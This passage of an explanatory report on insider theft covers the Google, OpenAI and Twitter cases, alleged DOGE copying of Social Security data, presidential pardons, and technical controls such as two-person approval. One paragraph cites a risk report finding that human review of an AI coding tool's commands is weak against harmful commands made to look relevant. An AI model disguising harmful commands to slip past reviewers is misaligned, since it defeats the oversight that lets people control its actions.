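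A spy who acts out of loyalty may accept a risk of prison that would deter someone who only wants to sell files, and may also have a government willing to take them in. But volunteers must contact a foreign government, which gives counterintelligence officers a chance to catch them early, if there are enough officers.

Herbig's 2017 edition covers leaks, illegal exports and economic espionage as well as traditional spying. The distinction between a spy and a dishonest employee is less clear when a foreign company wants the same secrets as its government, as the Ding case later showed.

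### The critical-path model

Investigators often find that a caught insider had been in visible trouble for a long time. Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, turned this observation into a model with four stages before the harmful act:

1. **Predispositions.** The person arrives with something that raises the risk, such as a history of breaking rules, serious difficulty getting on with others, some psychiatric conditions, or contacts who might exploit them.
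2. **Stressors.** Something then goes wrong at home, at work or with money. Examples are a divorce, a missed promotion or a large debt.
3. **Concerning behaviour.** The strain shows in what the person does. They may quarrel with managers, hide foreign travel or copy files they have no reason to need.
4. **A poor response by the organisation.** Managers may ignore the behaviour or investigate it badly. They may also respond so harshly that they make it worse, for example by dismissing an angry administrator whose passwords still work.

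Each stage makes a harmful act more likely, but most people who go through some or all of them never harm their employer. The model is therefore much better at explaining past cases than at predicting new ones. Suppose ten of a company's 10,000 employees would steal its secrets, and eight of those ten show the full pattern. If 5% of everyone else shows it too, the company will flag about 508 people, of whom only eight (1.6%) would steal. A flag could justify talking to someone or reviewing their access, but not accusing them.

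Employers control the fourth stage, but it could fail if an employee's powerful patron makes managers reluctant to investigate. The second stage may also be less useful for identifying protected insiders. An official who copies a database to please a president may have no debts, grievances or troubles at home, so a programme that looks for unhappy employees could miss such an official.

### Why these records can't measure deterrence

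The threat of punishment did not deter anyone in these collections. The collections omit people who wanted to steal but were too afraid of prison, as well as thieves who were never found.

Records of caught insiders don't show how many other people the threat of prosecution deterred. Suppose 100 employees at one company are tempted to steal, fear of prosecution stops 90, and the employer catches five of the other ten. At a second company, only ten employees are tempted, none of them fears prosecution, and the employer also catches five. The two companies' records would look the same, but if the threat of prosecution disappeared, thefts would rise from ten to 100 at the first company and stay at ten at the second.

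Court records can show fewer thefts even as thefts increase. Suppose an employer detects half of all thefts. If there are ten thefts and prosecutors take 80% of the detected cases, four reach court. If weaker enforcement then doubles the number of thefts to 20 and prosecutors take only 20% of the detected cases, two reach court. A dataset built from court documents would show theft falling by half.

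The people who get caught may also be less careful than those who don't. Studying them could lead a company to expect clumsier thieves than it faces.

Individual cases still show what investigators and prosecutors can do once someone discovers a theft, and how long that takes. There is no sign that the insiders in the three technology company cases below expected a pardon, unlike in the allegations about Social Security data. These cases therefore show roughly what companies get from criminal law when it is working normally.

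### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding wrote software that helped chips in Google's data centres work efficiently, so he was allowed to see the designs he took. They covered Google's own AI chips, the systems that link thousands of chips into a supercomputer, the software that assigns them work, and a custom network card. Google had restricted these secrets to employees whose work involved them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), but Ding was one of those employees.

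For almost a year from May 2022, he copied the contents of Google's files into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs, and uploaded more than 1,000 files to his personal cloud account. Google logged some transfers on its network and searched for suspicious ones, but the indictment alleges that this method helped him avoid immediate detection. Presumably a new PDF looked less suspicious than a copy of a known design document.

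A Chinese start-up emailed him less than a month after the uploads began, offering to make him its technology chief for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. He spent five months in China that winter and met investors there. By the end of May 2023, after the main uploads had stopped, he had founded a company of his own. He did not tell Google about either company.

Google noticed only when Ding uploaded more files from China on 2 December 2023. An investigator questioned him six days later. He said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files. Six days after signing, he booked a one-way flight from San Francisco to Beijing for 7 January.

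On 29 December, three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then cut off his access, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads. It also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at his office while Ding was in China. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight, and later obtained the contents of his cloud accounts.

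Google's first inquiry ended with a false statement from Ding, but the FBI used search warrants to obtain the files. The prosecution therefore achieved something that an employer's penalties could not, even though Ding's sentence was short.

But the investigation began 19 months after the first upload. Ding had plenty of time to give the files to somebody in China, and a search in California could not have recovered any copies there. It isn't clear that he gave them to anyone. His lawyer told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A better organised insider could have done much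 more damage in the same 19 months.

Ding doesn't seem to have been very afraid of prosecution. According to the indictment, he was in China on the day he signed the statement, and he returned to California afterwards. He may have believed that the statement had settled the matter. The threat of a long sentence does little to deter someone who thinks the company has stopped investigating.

The usual check on departing employees would have caught only part of this. The main uploads ended almost eight months before Ding resigned, outside CERT's 30-day window. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, but from his personal account, where Google's monitoring would have been less likely to detect the transfer.

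### The recording device at OpenAI

The OpenAI case has not gone to trial, and the defendant, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025, is presumed innocent. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on about 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed it two days earlier. Executives often used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with governments.

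The evidence against Alfozan comes largely from ordinary security work. Cameras had recorded him near the room, which he had no permission to use. Prosecutors allege that he returned on 5 October and looked behind the television, but OpenAI had already removed the recorder. *Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the company's security staff also found a second, similar recorder in his bag. The first was apparently a $14 hobbyist device. Investigators allege that he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card.

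On 8 October, prosecutors asked the court to keep the case against an OpenAI engineer secret because he might flee if he heard about it. The FBI arrested him the next day, and OpenAI dismissed him. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. The only charge is intercepting spoken communications, or trying to, which carries up to five years in prison.

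Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Prosecutors said the Saudi government had paid for one-way tickets for his wife and son, and that a member of the Saudi military booked them another flight after the first was cancelled. The defence said this man was a relative by marriage, and that Alfozan's wife had left because of her visa and planned to return.

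The judge's view of the case has changed as well. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that he refused bail on 19 October because of a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not return to court. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay any bond in full, which the judge compared to a blank cheque. But on 24 November he agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and an order to stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan was to put up half the bond himself, and three friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

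The defence for Alfozan, who is accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors answered that their investigation might not be finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Neither espionage nor an attempt to steal AI research has been proven.

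The authorities arrested the defendant only nine days after the discovery, while many FBI agents were working on immigration. This supports the expectation that an overstretched agency would still give attention to a leading AI company. The arrest also kept the defendant in the country for trial, which OpenAI could not have done by itself.

It could not undo any recording, though. The device had been in place for about two days, and the authorities have not said what it captured. Even the strictest limit on outgoing network traffic would not have stopped someone from recording a conversation. The room search and the cameras were more useful here, and neither depends on fear of prison. But they mainly limited the damage, since they didn't keep the recorder out of the room.

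### Saudi Arabia and Twitter

The Twitter case involved personal data rather than trade secrets, and it ended very differently for the two employees. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, managed media partnerships in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was a Saudi colleague. Prosecutors alleged that between November 2014 and May 2015, Saudi officials and an intermediary persuaded both men to look up the private details of users who had criticised the Saudi government. These included email addresses, phone numbers, birth dates and IP addresses, which can help locate someone. Abouammo allegedly received cash and a luxury watch.

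Twitter's managers eventually confronted Alzabarah about his access to user accounts. He asked the intermediary and others for help, left the United States the next day and resigned by email on the way, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. Soon after reaching Saudi Arabia, he got a job in which he allegedly continued to work for the kingdom. The charges against him remain unproven because he has never stood trial.

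Abouammo stayed, and when FBI agents questioned him in October 2018, he allegedly lied and gave them a false invoice. They arrested him in Seattle in November 2019, and a jury later convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, wire fraud and money laundering, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*.

The conviction punished one participant and put the operation on public record, which may have made other employees warier of similar offers. It did not help the users whose accounts were accessed, which the Justice Department said numbered more than 6,000. The arrest came more than four years after the period covered by the complaint, so anyone who wanted to identify a critic from a phone number had already had years to do so. Stopping the lookups while they were happening would have helped the users far more than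 a trial.

Judging by the numbers, Twitter's preventive controls also seem to have been weak. A limit on how many accounts an employee could view without a second person's approval might have stopped most of the lookups, though perhaps not the few that mattered most to the Saudi government.

### A safe country can be better than a pardon

Refuge abroad protects an insider in some ways that a pardon cannot. If a country won't extradite the insider, neither state nor federal prosecutors can bring them to trial in the United States, and a company that wins damages may be able to collect only property left there. This protection also doesn't depend on who is president. Saudi Arabia, like China, has no extradition treaty with the United States.

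Insiders who flee to avoid arrest must live in exile, which is a much greater loss for some people than for others. The researcher in the earlier worked example could sell files for $2 million and had a 50% chance of getting caught. If they could always leave the country before an arrest, and exile replaced all the other penalties, it would deter the theft only if avoiding exile were worth more than $4 million to them. An engineer with a family and a house in California might easily value it that highly, but someone returning to their home country, where a sponsor has a job waiting, might hardly count exile as a loss.

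Nationality is a poor way to identify such people. Most foreign engineers have no interest in stealing from their employer, Abouammo was an American, and citizens can flee too. A one-way ticket is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that someone will flee. After the jury convicted Ding, the judge found that he was not a flight risk and let him remain free until sentencing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

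Governments can sanction those abroad who benefit from a theft. The October 2026 sanctions on Ding's business network covered five Chinese entities, including his company and MiraclePlus, an investment firm that had backed it. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Such sanctions make the proceeds of a theft less valuable without requiring anyone's arrest. They would do much less against a foreign government that wants the data for itself, and the president could decide not to impose them.

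Whether an insider can escape to a refuge often depends on what happens in the first few days after discovery. Alzabarah left a day after Twitter confronted him, and Ding booked his flight within a week of his interview. In the OpenAI case, the charges were secret, so the suspect was arrested before the flight. A company that finds serious evidence of theft should therefore usually speak to the FBI before confronting the suspect, and quietly restrict the suspect's access in the meantime.

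That advice assumes the FBI will act. If the suspect has political protection, waiting for an arrest only gives them longer to copy files or destroy evidence. The company would do better to close all of the suspect's accounts at once and preserve the logs, even though this alerts the insider.

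## The Social Security data case and reported promises of pardons

Only one public case seems to involve an insider who allegedly said he expected a pardon. It concerns the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which serves more than 70 million people and keeps records on almost everyone in the country. The allegation comes from one anonymous whistleblower. The people and organisations involved deny it, and no investigator has publicly confirmed or rejected it. There is better evidence that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) mishandled the agency's data in other ways, and that President Trump has repeatedly talked about pardoning his officials.

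### The whistleblower's allegation

Trump created DOGE by executive order in January 2025 to cut costs and modernise government software. The order required agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems. About a dozen DOGE workers began arriving at SSA's headquarters in February 2025, mainly to look for fraud, such as benefits going to dead people.

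A software engineer who had worked for DOGE at SSA left for a government contractor that October. In January 2026, a whistleblower filed a complaint about him with SSA's inspector general. The Washington Post read the complaint, interviewed the whistleblower and published the story on 10 March. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the story, as *Whistleblower claims ex-DOGE member says he took Social Security data*.

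According to the complaint, the engineer told several co-workers that he had two restricted databases, at least one of them on a thumb drive. One was Numident, which records every Social Security number ever issued, along with details such as the holder's birth date, citizenship and parents' names. The other was the agency's file of people reported dead. Together they cover more than 500 million people, living and dead.

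The engineer allegedly asked the whistleblower to help him move data from the thumb drive to his personal computer. He wanted to "sanitize" the data by removing personal details and load it into his new employer's systems. Another colleague refused to help with the upload because it might be illegal. The engineer allegedly told this colleague that he expected a presidential pardon if the upload was illegal.

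According to the complaint, he kept his agency laptop and login details, which he supposedly said gave him "God-level" access to SSA's systems. The complaint does not allege that he succeeded in uploading anything.

The databases could plausibly fit on a thumb drive, since basic records on 500 million people would take up only about 100 gigabytes. File size is therefore no reason to dismiss the story, though it doesn't confirm it either. Sanitising the data would not have made the plan safe, because the original copy would still have contained everyone's details.

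### The denials and the inspector general's inquiry

The engineer's lawyer denied all alleged wrongdoing. The contractor said its "thorough" two-day investigation had found the claims unsubstantiated. SSA said the evidence showed that the allegation was false, and an SSA official told the Post that the engineer had returned his laptop and lost his access when he left. The Post could not independently confirm the accusations, so it named neither the engineer nor the company.

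The company was well placed to check whether anyone had loaded the data into its own systems. But it could not search the engineer's home for a thumb drive, and two days is a short time to investigate a possible copy of the whole country's Social Security records. Both the company and the agency would also have been embarrassed to find that the whistleblower was right. These are reasons to want an outside investigation, but they are not evidence that the engineer did it.

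The inspector general's office is better placed because it doesn't answer to the contractor and its criminal investigators can apply for search warrants. On 6 March it told the leaders of several congressional committees that it was reviewing an anonymous complaint about possible misuse of SSA data by a former DOGE employee. Fowler, Joffe-Block and Bond (2026) quote the letter in *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data*, and the Associated Press obtained it separately, according to Newsday. These reports establish that the inquiry exists, but not that the allegation is true.

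The office told Congress that giving further details could jeopardise an investigation and discourage other anonymous complaints. The concern about discouraging complaints is reasonable, since this whistleblower stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation and colleagues are often the only people who know about a theft. No result of the inquiry appears to be public. The office doesn't confirm or deny that law enforcement investigations exist, so its silence is not a sign of guilt or innocence.

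### American Oversight's lawsuit

The non-profit group American Oversight is suing SSA for its records. According to FedScoop's *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests* (2026), it filed the suit in a federal court in Washington on 11 November 2026 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents.

The lawsuit concerns three records requests. American Oversight filed one in October 2025 for senior officials' emails about Numident, cloud storage and risk assessments. It filed two more in April 2026 for emails and texts that mention thumb drives, personal devices, "god-level" access or pardons. SSA has not released any documents. It responded to the request for the engineer's messages by refusing to confirm or deny that records exist, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database* (2026).

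Even if American Oversight wins, the documents may not settle what happened. The engineer allegedly mentioned a pardon to a colleague after he had left the government, and the Freedom of Information Act covers the agency's records but not private conversations at a contractor. The most useful record would be a message from his time at SSA about both copying the data and the legal risk.

### What the government has admitted

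An earlier complaint is better supported because a senior official made it under his own name and supplied documents. Charles Borges, SSA's chief data officer for most of 2025, alleged in August 2025 that DOGE staff had copied Numident to a cloud server without the independent security monitoring that agency policy normally requires. The copy held records on more than 300 million people, and Borges said SSA apparently wasn't tracking who looked at it.

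SSA replied that the data was in a secure environment, "walled off from the internet". But an internal SSA assessment had put the chance of a breach with a "catastrophic adverse effect" at 35% to 65%, according to a report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Borges's complaint was about the risk of data theft, not an actual theft.

The strongest evidence comes from the Justice Department, which told a federal court in Maryland in January 2026 that DOGE staff had shared SSA data without the knowledge of agency officials. This was the first time the administration had acknowledged it, according to *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data* (2026), from Rep. Larson's office. The department had little reason to admit this in court unless it was true.

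According to the filing, DOGE staff shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service that SSA had not approved for storing it. SSA could not work out exactly what they had shared or whether it was still on the server. A DOGE employee also emailed people outside the agency an encrypted file that probably contained the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. Another employee signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. Some of the team could still access data after a judge had temporarily barred them from it.

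Days before the filing, SSA's commissioner had assured two senators that the agency's data was "secure and managed under strict security protocols". In July the senators complained that SSA still could not say for certain what data DOGE had shared, according to FedScoop's *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’* (2026). The agency may not know what left its systems, which is a reason to be cautious about its denial in the thumb drive case.

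The admissions don't prove either whistleblower right. American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* (2026) says the filing seems to confirm Borges's allegations, but the Post treats the breaches it discloses as separate from his complaint. The breaches also have no known connection to the thumb drive. The Maryland judge has since let the plaintiffs seek evidence about whether DOGE disobeyed her orders, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

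In June 2026 another whistleblower alleged that DOGE had planned to add 2.7 million people to Social Security's death records to trigger immigration enforcement. If true, this would be tampering rather than theft, and a limit on outgoing data would not have prevented it.

### What GAO could and could not find out

GAO, Congress's audit office, spent 18 months examining DOGE's access to data at six agencies and published the results on 29 September 2026 as *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected*. SSA was not one of the six, so the report is evidence about how DOGE operated in general, not about the engineer.

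Four of the agencies reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in total. These systems held personal information and handled functions including contracts, grants, staffing and finances. GAO could not determine how much the teams could see or change because the agencies didn't provide enough information. The table draws on FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026).

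| Agency | What it told GAO | What it left unclear or refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | DOGE staff had access to eight systems; six had a privacy briefing and another four finished security training | It gave limited documents and complained of an "undue burden" |
| Department of Education | Two of the six DOGE team members had access to its systems | How much access they had, and whether they could alter or delete website content |
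| Securities and Exchange Commission | Two DOGE staff took privacy and security training | Whether they needed more training to use a contracts system |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | DOGE staff had access to some systems | It didn't answer questions about security controls and disputed GAO's authority to ask |
| Small Business Administration | Nothing | Everything GAO asked about access and controls |
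| Department of Veterans Affairs | Nothing | Everything GAO asked about access and controls |

Three of the agencies declined to answer some questions, citing lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO rejected these reasons, noting that it had routinely obtained the same kind of information in earlier audits. The report shows that an outside auditor with a legal right to the records could not check whether anyone at the six agencies had misused data, though it does not establish that anyone had. The same lack of access would make it hard to detect an insider with political protection.

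The Treasury was more forthcoming, so GAO could identify which controls had failed there. GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) covers the bureau that makes most of the federal government's payments, including tax refunds and benefits. In early 2025, one DOGE employee could view, copy and print data from three of the bureau's payment systems. For a time, the bureau also accidentally let the employee create, change and delete data in one of those systems, but GAO found no sign that the employee had changed anything.

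The bureau gave the employee a laptop without first getting them to agree to its security rules. It had not set up its software to detect and block outgoing unencrypted payment information. The employee then sent such information to a DOGE team at another agency without approval. FedScoop reported that a DOGE employee also left without being told about, or agreeing to, the duty to keep protecting the data.

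These were mostly basic precautions the bureau failed to take, rather than rules somebody formally waived for DOGE. According to GAO's summary, the bureau had implemented five of the 14 controls GAO examined, although GAO's ratings for the four groups of controls seem to imply at least nine. By September the bureau had carried out none of GAO's six recommendations.

The missing signature weakens deterrence as well as security. GAO concluded that without it, the bureau "was not well positioned to hold the employee accountable". Someone who never agreed to the rules can more easily claim not to have known them, and so avoid discipline without a pardon.

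Some of GAO's findings favoured DOGE. A whistleblower alleged that DOGE staff had arrived at the National Labor Relations Board in March 2025, unlawfully accessed its case files and exposed them to theft. GAO checked the sign-in records for the team's accounts and found no sign-ins. But the records ran from 16 April to 25 July, so they don't cover the alleged events in March. The board's inspector general is investigating the allegations.

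### Trump's reported promises

The evidence that officials have heard talk of pardons is stronger than the evidence about the engineer. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article that To Vima republished, that Trump had repeatedly promised pardons to his top officials. "I'll pardon everyone who has come within 200 feet of the Oval," he reportedly said at one meeting, and people laughed. On an earlier occasion he reportedly said ten feet. In 2025 he reportedly told advisers that he would hold a news conference before leaving office to announce mass pardons.

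The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, replied that the Journal "should learn to take a joke, however, the President's pardon power is absolute". She did not deny in her reply that Trump made the remarks. Some of his aides took them seriously, partly because he often jokes about things that he later does. He also said publicly in November that he might issue preemptive pardons, which makes the earlier remarks harder to dismiss as only a joke.

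The details suggest that Trump was offering staff general reassurance rather than making secret deals. The Journal's sources knew of no offer to a particular person for a particular act. But Trump reportedly brought up pardons most often when staff worried that their decisions could lead to prosecution or a congressional investigation, which is when a promise is most likely to affect what they do next.

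He reportedly made a similar offer in his first term. Stephanie Grisham, then his press secretary, told him she was in trouble under the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by government employees. According to Grisham, Trump jokingly told her not to worry because he was the boss of the Hatch Act and would pardon her. Grisham didn't know of any real offer to a White House official in that term.

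Liz Oyer, who ran the Justice Department's pardon office until Trump fired her in March 2025, thought the promises could encourage officials to act more aggressively. She knows the system well, but this is a critic's prediction rather than a finding about what officials have done.

Most of the reported promises were to people close to the president. An engineer who had already left to work for a contractor was not an obvious recipient, although he might have expected Trump to look after anyone who had worked for DOGE.

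### Whom Trump has pardoned

An insider might learn more from the pardons Trump has already issued than from his jokes. By April 2026 he had granted clemency about 1,600 times in his second term, far more than in all of his first. But about 1,500 of those grants went to people charged over the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, so the total is a poor guide to an ordinary applicant's chances.

Those pardons are probably the most encouraging precedent for a loyal insider, since the recipients had broken the law in support of the president. But Trump left office in 2021 without pardoning the rioters, so they had to wait four years for him to return, and many went to prison in the meantime. An insider who commits a crime for a president late in a term could face the same wait, or a longer one if the president's party loses the next election.

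House Judiciary Democrats count at least 97 pardoned rioters, about 6% of the total, who have since been arrested for or convicted of new crimes. Without a comparable group that wasn't pardoned, we can't tell whether clemency made the rioters more likely to reoffend.

The Democrats also describe a change that could make a pardon more valuable to a thief. In his first term, Trump usually left fines and restitution (money a criminal court orders an offender to pay victims) in place when he shortened a prison sentence. In his second term he has often cancelled them, which by the Democrats' count has cost victims and taxpayers nearly $1.7 billion. For example, prosecutors sought $695 million in restitution from Trevor Milton, who founded an electric truck company and lied to its investors. Trump pardoned Milton two weeks after they filed that figure, before the judge had ruled on it.

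A company can still sue an insider after a pardon, but it might not receive restitution. If Trump pardoned Linwei Ding, for example, he could also cancel any restitution Ding had not yet paid.

### Earlier clemency for people who mishandled secrets

Presidents of both parties have forgiven insiders before. Three of the best-known cases involved classified information.

| Insider | What they did | Punishment before clemency | Clemency |
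|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Loring Morison, navy intelligence analyst | Gave a defence magazine secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier in 1984 | Two-year prison sentence | Pardon from President Clinton in January 2001 |
| John Deutch, director of the CIA | Kept classified files on home computers with internet connections in the 1990s | None, though he had agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour | Pardon from Clinton in January 2001, before prosecutors filed the charge |
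| Chelsea Manning, army intelligence analyst | Gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents in 2010 | 35-year prison sentence | Commutation from President Obama in January 2017 |

Neither leaker had much reason to expect clemency. Morison had finished his sentence long before Bill Clinton pardoned him, and Clinton was still governor of Arkansas when Morison leaked the photographs. Manning spent about seven years in custody, and the commutation left the conviction in place. Obama considered the original sentence disproportionate, which is a traditional reason for clemency and unrelated to protecting an ally.

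Deutch's case is more like the one that should worry a security team, because he had served in Clinton's government and the pardon saved him from any criminal conviction. But there is no sign that he took the files home because he expected a pardon. He seems to have been careless, and there was no evidence that he meant to give the secrets to anyone.

All three received clemency in the last few days of a presidency, as did Anthony Levandowski, whose case is the closest precedent for an AI engineer because it concerned a company's trade secrets. We can't tell from famous cases how often insiders get clemency, because failed applications get little attention. But these cases suggest that an insider without connections should expect clemency late in a presidency, if at all.

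### Biden's preemptive pardons

President Biden offered his side protection from the next administration before Trump did. At the end of his term, he issued preemptive pardons to several people, including members of his family and Anthony Fauci, who had led the government's infectious disease institute. He also pardoned his son Hunter, who had already been convicted, for any other federal offences he might have committed over almost 11 years.

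Biden's defence was that the next Justice Department might go after innocent people for political reasons. This argument is serious because even an investigation that finds nothing can drain someone's savings and ruin their reputation, and Trump had openly called for the prosecution of his opponents. A vengeful prosecutor also weakens the law, because the threat of punishment gives no one a reason to behave well if the innocent expect it as much as the guilty do.

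The drawback is that a pardon for everything someone did over many years protects the guilty as well as the innocent. It also sets a precedent. Michael LaRosa, who used to work for Biden, said Democrats had "cracked the door open" and "can't now complain about Donald Trump walking through it".

For an insider deciding whether to break the law, when a pardon is promised matters more than which president was worse. Biden's pardons came after the conduct they covered, and there is no public sign that he had promised them when the recipients acted. They could not have encouraged those acts, but may have led later officials to expect similar treatment. Trump has reportedly promised pardons to people who still have years of decisions to make. A president who wanted only to protect staff from revenge could pardon them for specific lawful decisions at the end of the term, without mentioning it beforehand.

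### Did the prospect of a pardon change anything?

If everything in the complaint is true, the engineer mentioned the pardon only after he had the data, when a colleague was refusing to help him use it. He might have been relying on a pardon all along. People also often find excuses after they have decided what to do, so he might equally have copied the files without thinking about the law and come up with the pardon when someone objected.

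He may not have thought he was breaking the law. According to the complaint, he also told the whistleblower that he was allowed unrestricted access to Social Security data. The Supreme Court had allowed DOGE staff such access in 2025, but not outside contractors. If he misunderstood that, clearer rules when he left the agency might have helped more than a stronger threat of prosecution.

If the account is accurate, fear of the law stopped the colleague from helping, even though the engineer had allegedly talked of a pardon. The colleague had no particular reason to think that the president would pardon them too. The law may therefore still deter people without political protection from helping an insider who has it. That protection helps an insider more if they can copy a database alone, which is a good reason to require a second person's approval.

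DOGE's better-documented breaches don't show that promises of pardons were the cause either. Nobody has reported that the staff who used Cloudflare or emailed the file of names and addresses expected a pardon. The staff were in a hurry, had unusually broad access and often worked around the agency's normal procedures. At the Treasury, GAO blamed the employee's rule-breaking on missing controls. Staff might have behaved the same way if the president had never mentioned pardons.

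The reported promises are therefore a reason to take the risk seriously, but they don't show how large it is. A better test would compare people who had the same access to the same databases but different reasons to expect protection, such as political appointees and career officials. If the appointees started to copy more data without permission after hearing about pardons, and the career officials did not, the promises would be a likely explanation. The test would need detailed records of who had access to what and how they used it, much of which GAO requested from six agencies but could not get.

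## Technical controls that work without the fear of punishment

According to the whistleblower in the Social Security case, the engineer already had two databases when a colleague refused to help him. A technical control can obstruct an insider before the data leaves, and it works the same whether or not the insider expects a pardon. The four most important controls are restricting access to fewer people, requiring approval from more than one person, confidential computing, and limiting outgoing data. The evidence for them comes mostly from laboratory tests, simple arithmetic and the companies' own accounts. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of theft rates with and without them.

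### Fewer people, for less time

The cheapest control is to take access away from people who don't need it. Most employees who use a model need its answers rather than its weights, so a company can let them send questions to a server that returns only text. It can then shorten the list of people who can read the weights. As in the earlier example, a list of 20 people is much less likely to include a thief than a list of 100.

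A company can also make access expire. An employee requests access for a particular job, gets it for a few hours and then loses it automatically. If 100 researchers each need the weights for four hours a week, replacing permanent access with expiring access reduces the number of accounts that can open the weights at any given moment from 100 to two or three on average.

Granting access only on request and for a limited time is a big improvement against an outsider with a stolen password. It helps less against an insider, who can request access and copy the files during the permitted hours. But the insider has to give a reason, and somebody else can refuse the request. Expiry also prevents people who leave from keeping their access, even if a manager forgets to close the account or would rather keep it open.

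AI companies have been tightening access to model weights and sensitive work. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centres. By February 2026, Anthropic required employees with privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour and allowed only approved devices to connect to systems containing weights. According to Futurism's summary of a *Financial Times* report, OpenAI has reduced the number of employees who can see sensitive work or discuss it in certain spaces, a practice it calls "information tenting".

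Personal databases need a different version of this control, because caseworkers have to see records to do their jobs. An agency can let them open records one at a time, only for cases they are working on, and let nobody export the whole table. A caseworker limited to 50 records a day could view about 12,500 a year and would need 24,000 years to copy 300 million. The limit would not stop a caseworker from looking up a former spouse.

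### Approval by a second person

With multi-party authorisation, software or hardware blocks an action until two or more people approve it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how this works for model weights. To request access, an employee logs in with a physical security key, writes a justification and waits for a second person to authorise the request. Approved access lasts for a limited period.

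Software that manages approvals usually has an administrator, who may be able to bypass it. Splitting the encryption key between two approvers is stronger because neither part can unlock the weights alone, so there is no setting for an administrator to change. Thiergart and colleagues accept either method in their draft standard, but require at least one person with the highest clearance to take part in every operation on the weights.

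How much this helps depends on whether the approvers are independent. Suppose 5% of approvers would knowingly approve a theft. The chance that two of them both do so is

chance that the first agrees × chance that the second agrees, given that the first did

If two approvers each have a 5% chance of agreeing to a theft and decide independently, the chance that both agree is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, which is one theft attempt in 400. If both answer to the same protector, the second will probably agree whenever the first does, and the chance approaches 5%. Adding a third approver with the same protector would hardly reduce it, but adding one who is independent of the first two would lower it to about 0.25%.

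This calculation assumes two approvers besides the requester. In the procedure Anthropic describes, the requester is one of the two people involved, so a malicious employee has to get past only one colleague. The chance of success is then 5%, even if that colleague is completely independent.

An insider should not be able to choose who approves their request. In a pool of 20 approvers, there is a 64% chance that at least one would collude, and a well-connected insider may know which one. Software can pick the approver at random and report refused requests to the security team, so that the insider can't keep asking until someone agrees.

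Honest approvers can also fail by not paying attention. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a similar problem with employees who review commands written by the company's AI coding tool. The reviews seem weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because nearly every command is harmless and reviewers stop being careful. If 20% of approvers click "yes" without reading and 5% of the rest would collude, a single approver fails 24% of the time and two independent approvers both fail about 6% of the time. Companies should therefore require approval only for rare and serious actions, such as copying the weights, not for every login.

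A second approval also takes time, which can be dangerous in an emergency. A sensible rule is to require two people to start a large transfer but let either one stop it.

### Hiding the weights from administrators

System administrators can usually read whatever is in the memory of the machines they run. Confidential computing is meant to take that ability away by processing the data inside a protected part of a chip. For model weights, it works roughly as follows:

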